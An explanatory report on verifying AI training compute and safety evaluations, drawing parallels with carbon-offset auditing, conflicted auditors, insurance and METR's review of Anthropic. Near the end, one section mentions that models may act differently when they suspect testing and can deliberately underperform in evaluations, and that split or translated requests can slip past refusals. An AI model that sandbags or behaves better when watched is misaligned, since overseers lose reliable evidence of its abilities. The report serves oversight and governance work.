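The most direct method would be for the chips to count their own operations and sign the result. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips can already sign a statement of their identity and firmware, called an attestation, but it doesn't show how much training they have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a secure processor alongside each AI chip. When a chip passed an intermediate result to another, the secure processor would attach a signed receipt recording how many operations had gone into it. Adding up the receipts, back to the initial random weights, would give the total for the finished model.

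The receipts have to identify where each operation took place, or the total would count some operations many times. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log covering a million sources would need only about 30 megabytes. A developer could still load a half-trained model as if it were ordinary data, which would reset the model's count to zero. One suggested remedy is to stop a job at 10^26 FLOP and impose a three-month delay before a new job could continue it.

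No chip on sale has this system, and adding it to new chips would still leave millions of existing chips without it. Both sides would also have to trust the secure processor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single inspection method can rule out tampering with a chip's design or manufacture by a highly capable adversary. Nobody can repair such a flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Their own gateway therefore avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust.

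### Accounting for every chip-hour

Most of these methods examine one declared run or recognise one type of work. Compute accounting combines them to look for undeclared runs. The verifier adds up every confirmed use of a group of chips and compares the sum with the chips' total capacity.

Suppose a verifier examines 90 days of activity at a site with 10,000 H100s, which is 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the site could have performed 3.1 × 10^25 operations in that time.

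| Use | Million chip-hours | How the verifier checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.6 | Replayed a sample of segments |
| Serving customers | 10.0 | Re-ran a sample of answers |
| Small experiments | 1.5 | Replayed a sample |
| Idle time and repairs | 1.5 | Compared with power readings |
| **Explained** | **18.6** | |
| **Unexplained** | **3.0** | |

The unexplained time is 14 percent of the total, enough for about 4.3 × 10^24 operations. If the developer had used it to continue the declared run, the model's actual training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would have had to notify the Commission.

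Recomputation might explain most of the gap. If the chips did 50% more work than the developer declared, as in the example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the training run would have taken 2.8 million more chip-hours. The verifier could test this explanation by replaying a segment of the run with the developer's code and settings and timing it. The accounts also have to include experiments, even if the law leaves them out of the model's total, because the developer could otherwise hide training in those chip-hours.

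Serving customers is the largest entry, so it is the easiest place to hide training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a developer that claims to use 80 percent of its chips for inference when the whole site is training one model. A verifier can check a sample of answers with little compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that re-running 50 batches of requests a day would take about 0.001 percent of the compute used by a service as large as OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. Re-running 500 batches of very long texts would take 0.16 percent. However, a correct answer doesn't show how long the chips took to produce it. A developer could serve customers efficiently, declare a slower rate and train a model in the time saved, so the verifier also has to measure the speed.

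The accounts need to be more precise at larger sites. In this example, an extra 2 × 10^24 FLOP would take the declared run past the EU's threshold, so the verifier would have to account for all but about 6 percent of the chip-hours. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would use only about 3 percent of the chip-hours, and an estimator with a typical error of 10 percent would be far too imprecise to detect it. A hidden run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would use about a third of the chip-hours, which a verifier would have a much better chance of noticing.

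*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates compute accounting as moderately feasible and expects it to take less than a year to develop. That seems optimistic for the EU's threshold, because the classifiers and meters have been tested only on a small scale or in simulations. The accounts also cover only the chips the verifier knows about. A developer could still split one large run into several that appear unrelated, so the verifier has to check the starting weights of each.

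### Trade secrets and private data

Knowing the number of parameters and training tokens would help a competitor copy a developer's methods, and records of inference contain customers' conversations. Figures for chips and hours are usually less sensitive, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. Cloud providers could also breach their duty of confidentiality by handing over a customer's records.

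Physical instruments can also reveal more than the verifier needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used signals leaking from chips to recover a model's design and weights. Other researchers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, so a verifier may be able to record much less detail. A building's power meter should reveal even less about individual conversations.

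When the verifier has to examine evidence closely, the usual proposal is for the developer to commit to it first and then reveal only a sample. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines this with two sets of computers, one trusted by each side. Both sets repeat the sampled computation, and the two sides compare the results under controlled conditions. Cankaya would also disconnect the equipment from outside networks and wipe its memory. In the gateway design, an optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave. Cankaya wrote the paper as a draft for outside experts to criticise, with an agreement between rival countries in mind.

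*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some methods for checking how people use chips could also give a government far-reaching control over the chips. It suggests limiting this risk by having owners supply data when they choose to prove something, without permanent remote monitoring. This suits developers that want to show they have obeyed the law, but a developer with a reason to refuse could withhold its data.

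Privacy also limits who can check a verifier's work. Outsiders can recheck a forest project with free satellite images, but they could not recheck evidence from inside a secure facility. They would have to trust the verifier's conclusion, or that of a second verifier with the same access.

### What a correct total leaves open

A verified total would settle whether a model had crossed a compute threshold, but would give little evidence of whether its developer had complied with other rules. Two runs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP count the same even if one used forbidden data. Cankaya also wants the proposed system to distinguish training from inference and to confirm that a developer runs only approved models for permitted purposes. The system would therefore record each forward pass, including when it ran and on what hardware.

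A single total also treats every operation as equally important. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that this underestimates models trained to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used for the initial training of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, but improved performance far more per operation. Under Erben and colleagues' proposed 20 percent allowance, a developer could leave a stage of that size out of its total unless the regulator asked for it.

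## Recording and checking safety evaluations

Regulators and customers also rely on safety evaluations to learn what a model will do. In a typical evaluation, testers send the model hundreds of requests it should refuse and score the replies. Suppose a developer reports that it sent a model 500 requests for help with weapons, that the model gave useful help with 10 of them, and that this meets the company's limit of 2 percent. An outsider would need different evidence to check each part of that report.

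| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested this model | A published hash of the weights | Customers may get it with other instructions or tools |
| It used this test | A commitment to the questions and scoring rules, made beforehand | The questions may be too easy |
| It ran the test as stated | A signed statement from secure hardware, or a cryptographic proof | The hardware may have a flaw, or part of the test may lie outside the proof |
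| The model helped with 10 requests | The same statement or proof, if it covers the scoring | The scoring rules may misjudge some replies |
| Customers now use the same model | The same hash, attached to each reply | The developer may have changed the filters around the model |
| The model is safe enough to release | No comparable evidence | The test may not predict behaviour in use |

Outsiders can confirm very little about AI developers' safety evaluations today. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compares AI with operating systems, whose makers now commonly publish a hash for each component. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) points out that the software for testing AI models may be open source, but nobody outside the company can confirm that the system tested is the one customers use, or that the transcript is complete.

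### Registering a test in advance

A developer can mislead people with accurate results by publishing only the favorable ones. Suppose the model in the example actually helps with 3 percent of such requests. In a random sample of 500, it would help with 15 on average, but by chance it would help with 10 or fewer about 11 percent of the time. A developer that drew ten separate samples and reported only the best would meet its 2 percent limit about 70 percent of the time. A ledger could preserve that published score accurately without revealing that the developer had selected it.

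Medical journals faced a similar problem with drug companies that published favourable trials and shelved the others. Since 2005, leading journals have required researchers to register a trial before they enrol the first patient. An AI developer could similarly register a test in a transparency log before running it. The entry would contain a hash of the weights, a commitment to the questions and scoring code, the number of attempts at each question, the passing mark and a date for the result. If the date passed without a result, anyone reading the log would know it was missing.

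A developer that commits to the model's weights before the testers reveal any questions can't train the model to refuse those particular requests. If the testers also commit to their questions before they see the model, they can't pick ones they already know it will pass or fail.

Testers often want to keep their questions secret after an evaluation so that they can reuse them. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) suggest that a company or regulator could keep a test set private and publish only its hash. They acknowledge that a score on a test nobody else has seen is "information-free in a vacuum". Such scores could still show that a new model did better than an old one on the same hidden questions.

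Registration can't reveal tests that a developer never registered. A developer could rehearse in private with similar questions and register only the test it expected to pass. Answering 500 short questions might occupy a few chips for a few minutes, so even careful compute accounting wouldn't detect it. Fixed questions also work less well for tests in which experts try to trick a model into misbehaving, because the experts change their approach as they learn. They could register their hours, tools and goals, but not every prompt.

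### Tests inside secure hardware

Developers don't want to give testers a model's weights for fear of losing them, and testers don't want to give developers their questions for fear that the developers will train on them. A trusted execution environment can help. This protected part of a computer encrypts its memory and prevents the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there. The chip can also sign an attestation of which software it loaded.

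Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The protected environment starts from published software, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement linking the key to that software.
2. The developer and the testers check the statement. The developer then sends the weights in encrypted form, and the testers do the same with their questions and scoring code.
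3. The environment decrypts everything, runs the test and calculates a single overall score.
4. It signs the score together with hashes of the weights, questions and code, and publishes the result in a transparency log.

The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising text and toxic replies. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the same model on an ordinary AI chip. At 1.84 tokens a second, a test that needed a million tokens would take over six days. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors, and the protection itself roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that AI chips with similar protection could reduce the total overhead to about five times. When they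 wrote, however, that protection did not extend to several AI chips working together, which the largest models require.

Limited memory also required compressing the model to 4 bits per weight. The design lets the hardware certify that the compressed copy came from the full model, so a developer could test the copy and release the original. But the certificate doesn't show that the two behave alike. The compressed copy answered 51.4 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the full model. Testing the compressed copy for dangerous knowledge could similarly understate the full model's risk.

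Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which result to believe. Repeating the test makes a false score less likely but a leak more likely, because an attacker could steal the weights or the questions by breaking into any one of the environments. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar arrangement for rival countries, in which each side reviews the code and learns only the final result. The board thinks this arrangement is unlikely to withstand every attack a government could mount.

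### Proving a score cryptographically

Zero-knowledge proofs could allow evaluations to be checked mathematically, without trusting the hardware. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the test, and attaches to each answer a proof that it came from a model whose weights match that hash. Another proof can confirm the overall score without revealing the individual answers.

South and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this for many kinds of model, but only for small ones. Proving a single step of inference for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte prover key. Checking the proof took less than three seconds.

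Proofs have since become much cheaper. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the complete output of a model with 32 billion parameters, more than 100,000 times as large as the earlier model. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia chip and cost 6.4 cents. If each of the 500 requests in the example and its reply totaled 4,096 tokens, proving the whole test would take about 13 hours and cost $32, and the proofs would fill about 70 gigabytes.

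Like the proof systems for training, Sable works in whole numbers, so its proofs apply to an integer version of the model, not the original that AI chips normally run. The integer version chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. A developer that wanted the proofs to apply to the model its customers use would have to serve them the integer version. Sable's proofs also leak a little information. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

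FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, does hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a way for a company to commit to a model and then show that each response came from it. According to Solberg, FlashProve can prove the output of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion for each token, at about 111 tokens a second on one H100. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model normally. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 times. This overhead hardly matters for a test of 500 requests, but few companies would pay it for every reply to a customer.

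Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, describes several things it leaves unchecked. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at once, and by default each proof covers only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. It doesn't check how the software chose at random among likely words, and if someone cuts a reply short, the proof treats it as a shorter reply. This matters in a safety test because a dangerous answer might look harmless if it stopped after the opening sentence.

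A faster option is to check only part of the computation. *zkLLM*, an earlier proof system, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that its method commits to the same computation in 5.8 milliseconds. The developer then reveals only the values along a path through the network and the weights involved. This check could miss errors outside that path, just as a verifier who replays a sample of training steps could miss errors in the other steps.

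The results of complicated tests are harder to prove. If testers ask a model to write a program and then run it, the proof has to cover both steps. When a model spends hours browsing websites and using software, most of what affects the result happens outside the model. Allen and colleagues explain that a certificate can show that a program fetched data from a particular website, but not that the website was right or that the program does what people wanted. South and colleagues accept this limit, calling their own proofs "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

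### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A company could test one model and serve another. The company, or a reseller that passes customers' requests to several providers, might switch to a cheaper model to save money. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues propose running the released model in protected hardware too. Each reply would come with a signed statement linking the reply to the prompt, the hash of the weights and the published test score.

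South and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, which they call "predict, then prove". The company answers immediately, and customers or auditors later challenge it to prove that some of the replies came from the right model. If it had used the wrong model for 1 percent of replies, 300 random challenges would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those replies. When challenged on that reply, the company would either fail to produce a proof or reveal a different hash.

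Parts of this are already in commercial use. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes services that process encrypted prompts in protected hardware and keep public logs of which code ran and when, so that an auditor can later check a particular day. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service. These companies mainly want to protect customers' privacy, but the certificates could also identify the model. The certificates don't make a provider trustworthy in every respect. Miller reports that OpenRouter disconnected three providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to catch anyone who misused them. One of the three apparently ran models only in protected hardware.

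Even if the weights match those tested, the system may have changed. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a model can do more when it has tools, a lasting memory, more time to reason or several attempts at a problem. None of these changes the weights, so their hash stays the same. A developer could instead hash the whole system, including its instructions, filters and tools. But companies update these often, and after every correction to a filter, the service's hash would no longer match that of the tested version. Testers would need a rule for deciding which changes require a new test, and setting it would take judgement.

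Ansari examined 20 ways to govern models in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial service. None would be adequate against a government determined to lie about which model it was running.

### What a safety score measures

Even if all of this worked, and everyone agreed that the right model was tested and that it helped with 10 of the 500 registered requests, they could still disagree about whether the model was safe.

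Nobody has an independent measurement of a model's safety to compare with a test score, so the score depends on decisions that the testers make. Biomass and computation, by contrast, are physical quantities that can be checked independently. Researchers can check an equation for a tree's mass by felling the tree and weighing it, and engineers can check a counter of chip operations by running a job of known size. Researchers might in principle find an independent measurement of safety by examining a model's internal workings, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques inadequate and says that even developers find many properties of their models difficult to verify.

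The result of a safety evaluation depends partly on which requests the evaluator sends. A model might refuse 500 direct questions about weapons but answer the same questions when a user splits them into innocent-looking steps or asks in another language. Such a model would get a nearly perfect score on a test made up only of direct questions.

Evaluators also choose how hard to try to draw out what a model can do. The full version of Llama 3.1 that Schnabl and colleagues tested scored 58.9 percent on general knowledge. A published score was 66.7 percent, and they attribute the difference to its prompts, which included five worked examples. The number of attempts can matter far more. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, a test that allows one attempt will give a success rate of about 2 percent. Someone who tried 100 times would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding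 at least once, and one success would be enough if they could recognise it. A developer that wants a reassuring result can therefore try less hard without recording anything false.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, and recent models sometimes say they suspect this. Such remarks don't prove that the suspicion makes them behave better, but testers can't assume they would act the same way with real users. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. If a model did this inside protected hardware, the hardware would accurately certify a score that understated the model's abilities.

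### The resemblance to a carbon baseline

A Peruvian forest-credit project used a more accessible forest as its reference area, which made its baseline unsuitable. Recording every boundary, sample plot and signature on a blockchain would not have fixed this. A safety score also depends on a judgement, in this case about what a model would do for people who are more persistent or more devious than the testers. In both cases, an auditor can confirm that a developer followed an approved method, but several approved methods may give very different answers.

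Once customers use a model, its behaviour may contradict its safety evaluation. Carbon-offset baselines can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a forest without the project. But evidence from customers' use comes only after the developer has released the model. Rare failures may take months to appear, and a criminal who gets useful help from a model is unlikely to report it.

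Supporters of evaluations can fairly reply that an imperfect measurement is better than none, and that repeating it reduces the uncertainty. Suppose five teams each send 500 new requests to a model whose true rate of helping with such requests is 3 percent, and all five publish their results. The chance of measuring a rate of 2 percent or less is about 11 percent for a single team, but roughly 0.1 percent when the five teams' results are combined.

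Repeating a safety test with several teams removes only the errors that differ between them. If all five teams send direct requests and the model complies only with disguised ones, they will reach the same wrong conclusion. Teams that use different methods are more informative, as they were in the studies of forest credits. A bad result in a safety test can be more decisive than those studies. If one team gets a working weapon design from a model, the model can produce one, even if the other teams failed to get it. A failure by every team is less conclusive, because a more skilful team might still succeed.

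Registered tests and published hashes make repeated testing more useful because they show whether all the teams examined the same model and whether anyone withheld a result. Time is a harder constraint. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. By the time five teams finished testing a model, its developer might already have replaced it.

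## Who pays the auditor, and what happens when a claim is false

An auditor approved each of the over-credited forest and cookstove projects before a registry issued it credits. Some auditors may have been careless or deceived, but the companies they were checking had hired them, which gave even careful auditors a reason to be lenient. American lawmakers are now considering similar arrangements for AI.

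### How offset auditors get hired

An audit firm needs accreditation before it can check carbon projects. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, assesses the firm's staff and procedures against ISO 14065, an international standard for greenhouse-gas verifiers. The registry then lists the firm as approved for certain types of project. A project developer chooses a firm from the list, negotiates a fee and pays it.

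Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explain how being paid by developers affects auditors in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*. Auditors compete for developers' business and know that developers are unlikely to rehire a firm that rejects many credits. Suppose a firm earns $40,000 for an audit and expects five more from the same developer. It risks losing $200,000 of future work if it refuses to approve an inflated claim, but it will probably lose nothing by approving the claim unless somebody discovers the error years later, and perhaps not even then. Giles says that four auditors approved the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe, which received as many as 30 times the credits it deserved, and that all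 four were still auditing in 2025.

Giles and Coglianese also describe an unconscious bias towards the client. In one experiment, auditors told to imagine working for the seller in an invented transaction tended to favour the seller's view, even though no money was at stake. In another, researchers tried to reduce the bias by making auditors explain their reasoning to a board, but this made it worse. The bias has most effect where the evidence leaves room for judgement, and setting a forest baseline requires a great deal of judgement.

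Auditors say they check whether a project followed the registry's methodology, but registries and developers often tell buyers that auditors ensure the credits are real. An auditor could therefore honestly report that a project had complied even though the project's choice of reference area had inflated its credits.

### The audits of 95 projects

Coglianese and Giles set out their case in July 2025 in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, an editorial in *Science*, and in a longer report. They looked up who had audited 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice growing and cookstoves that Verra or peer-reviewed research had already identified as seriously over-credited. The projects had undergone 305 audits, and 21 of the 33 auditors then approved by Verra had carried out at least one.

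Coglianese and Giles wanted to know whether a few bad firms had approved most of the bad projects. Almost two-thirds of the firms were involved, so that explanation looks unlikely. But they selected only projects that had gone wrong, so the figures don't measure how often auditors fail, and they say the sample does not represent the whole market. They also had no comparison group of projects whose auditors had been chosen by someone else, so the figures don't show that payment caused the failures. For evidence of that, they rely on research into auditing in other industries.

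Verra responded five days after the editorial appeared. According to REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, which reprints Coglianese and Giles's replies, Verra defended its system as rigorous, pointed to its new methodologies and said that the critics' sources seemed to have started from their conclusion. It also argued that other industries let companies pay their own auditors. Coglianese and Giles replied that Verra had not disputed the conflict of interest. Better methodologies might improve the credits, they wrote, but would not make the auditors independent. They added that Verra has its own conflict when it supervises auditors, because its fees depend on the number of credits.

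The auditors' trade association, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, accused Coglianese and Giles of selective sampling and of misunderstanding auditors' work. It said that the registry is responsible for issuing credits. Coglianese and Giles answered that buyers might be disheartened to learn this, after years of hearing that auditors guaranteed the credits.

Verra is right that the causes of over-crediting varied, and that new baselines should remove some of them. But it doesn't explain in its reply why so many different auditors accepted the old baselines.

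### The Gujarat experiment

Better evidence about payment comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual environmental audit. The state certified the auditors and could decertify them for false reporting, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

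The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers left about half of the factories under the old system and changed the rules for the rest:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
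4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

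The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that certification alone achieves little, because the auditors who reported 7 percent already held certificates they could lose.

The repeat measurements were possible because engineers could return to the same chimney and take another sample. Any large difference would count against the auditor. In a forest project, a second crew could remeasure the trees but not the baseline, so an auditor who had accepted an inflated baseline would still pass. A training run is more like the chimney, because a second verifier could replay different segments of the run, or check the same chip-hours again, and compare the results with the first verifier's report.

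### Remedies for bad credits

A carbon registry could copy the Gujarat system by charging developers a levy, assigning auditors at random from those qualified for the project, and paying a second firm to repeat part of the work. At five cents a credit, a project that earned 300,000 credits would pay $15,000. But the lists of auditors are short, and some projects need auditors who know a particular forest or language. A registry whose income rises with every credit might also prefer lenient firms, so a body without that interest would have to assign the auditors.

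Other remedies deal with credits that have already gone wrong. Forest projects contribute credits to a common reserve, usually called a buffer pool, which works like mutual insurance. If a fire destroys a protected forest, the registry cancels reserve credits to match the lost carbon, and buyers keep theirs. This works only if the reserve is large enough. In 2022 Grayson Badgley and colleagues at CarbonPlan estimated that wildfires had used up, in less than ten years, at least 95 percent of the credits that California had set aside for a century of fire risk. The pool also wasn't designed to cover credits that were false from the start.

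If credits turn out to be false, the registry can cancel any that remain unsold and make the developer replace the rest. Replacement is possible because credits are interchangeable, but a bankrupt developer may be unable to buy new ones. The replacements may also overstate their reductions. If they were no better than the credits in the large review by Probst and colleagues, 100 of them would represent fewer than 16 tonnes of actual emission reductions.

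Someone has to bear the loss when a project developer can't pay. In California's cap-and-trade system, the polluting company that used a credit must replace it if the state finds it invalid. In 2014 the state invalidated about 89,000 credits from an Arkansas plant that destroyed refrigerant gases, because the plant had breached its waste permit. Making buyers liable gives them a reason to investigate credits or insure against losing them. But a small buyer can hardly investigate a forest in another country, and even a large one may be unable to judge the forest's baseline.

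*Draft Proposal for a Unified Carbon Market*, by Pande, Burgess and colleagues, describes a market with a global cap on emissions, which countries would opt into. A new Measurement, Accounting, Risk-Management, and Verification Institution (MARVIN), separate from the market's regulator, would do the measuring. It would also standardise measurement and set verification rules designed to prevent conflicts of interest. Pande, who also worked on the Gujarat experiment, and the other researchers discussed the proposal with an economic council advising the 2025 UN climate summit.

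MARVIN would also deal with risk in advance. Projects would receive a cautious number of permits at first, and later monitoring would show whether that number was justified. Some would have to provide collateral in case the carbon did not stay out of the air. In an invented example, a developer selling $1 million of permits might deposit $200,000 and lose part of it if satellites later showed that some of the forest had gone. The deposit would be available even if the developer went bankrupt.

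Pande and colleagues argue that satellites and better statistical methods now make baselines more credible. MARVIN would still have to estimate them, but its staff would not lose a client by choosing a lower estimate. Getting countries to create MARVIN may be harder than measuring baselines, because many of those countries have projects to sell and might resist an institution that regularly reduced their income.

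### Licensed verifiers for AI

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 resemble the narrower kind of carbon audit, because they check compliance with rules about a safety framework that the AI developer writes. An AI developer might follow a weak framework perfectly, just as a forest project developer can follow a weak methodology. If AI developers also choose and pay their auditors, those auditors will face the same pressure to approve as carbon auditors do.

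Several other proposals would give private verifiers a larger role. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a system in which the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed an early version called "regulatory markets". The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for another, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

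Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that legislators and civil servants know less about advanced AI than the companies building it, and that any rules they write will soon be out of date. Private verifiers, they say, would understand the technology better, and competition would push them to improve their tests. The government could withdraw the licence of any verifier that performed badly.

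The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a multi-year pilot. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and certification by one will strengthen a developer's position in a lawsuit but not make it immune. A California bill, SB 813, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from liability, but it failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

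AI Frontiers objects that under these arrangements developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. Verifiers would then compete for the approval of the companies they check, which would work against safety. Given two verifiers with equally good tests, a developer in a hurry would prefer the one more likely to let it release its model. Connecticut's scheme gives developers another reason to choose a lenient verifier, because a certificate would also be worth money in court.

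Supporters of private verification can reply that the government would license the verifiers and watch for leniency. Accreditation of carbon auditors and certification of auditors in Gujarat were supposed to do the same, but neither prevented widespread false or mistaken approvals. Licensing would work better if the agency repeated some of each verifier's tests and removed verifiers whose results it could not reproduce. The agency could repeat tests of a training-compute claim fairly easily. For a claim that a model is safe, the agency and the verifier might disagree for legitimate reasons, and the agency would need experts as good as the verifier's, which supporters of private verification doubt that agencies have.

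A state with five approved verifiers could instead assign them to developers at random and pay them from a common levy. Developers would no longer choose their verifier, but private verifiers would still do the work. This would also weaken the competition that supporters count on, unless the state rewarded verifiers in another way, such as giving more work to those who found problems that others had missed. That could encourage trivial findings. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by rewarding accuracy, which could be checked against the engineers' own readings.

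### Mandatory insurance

As an alternative, AI Frontiers proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer assessing the risk would have to pay if it was wrong, whereas a verifier that made the same mistake would still collect its fee. Suppose an insurer estimates that a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of insured damage. To break even before expenses, it must charge $10 million a year. If the true chance is 3 percent, it will lose an average of $20 million a year.

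An insurer therefore has a reason to send in its own engineers, ask for stronger security, and charge careless developers more. It may also lower its prices to win customers, but each underpriced policy puts its own capital at risk.

Insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims. They have no such record for severe AI accidents, and a new model may differ greatly from the last, so the premium could be little more than a guess. A rare disaster might also cost more than the insurer and the developer own between them. They would then not bear the full loss, and would have too little incentive to prevent it. The American nuclear industry has had this problem since the 1950s. Reactor operators have to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Congress limits what they owe beyond that.

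Insurance also covers only losses that somebody can prove in court. If a developer understated its training compute and the model harmed nobody, there would be no claim to pay. A policy could require accurate records and become void if the developer had falsified them, which would give the developer a reason to be honest. But the insurer would need a way to check those records, and would have to persuade the developer to allow the checks.

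### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, took no payment from Anthropic for a recent study of the company's research. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. But Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and the wording of Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of AI.

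The later study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. The company gave them data that could not have come from satellites or public documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of that data, which includes training compute in each domain, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

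METR also learned when each internal model became available to most Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that an outsider who watches only public releases would miss models already being used to help build their successors. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Their evidence included a composite benchmark score that had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

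Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

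#### What the access achieved

The access did expose a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to Brinsa, the risk report that Anthropic published in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. A private version that METR read put it only slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

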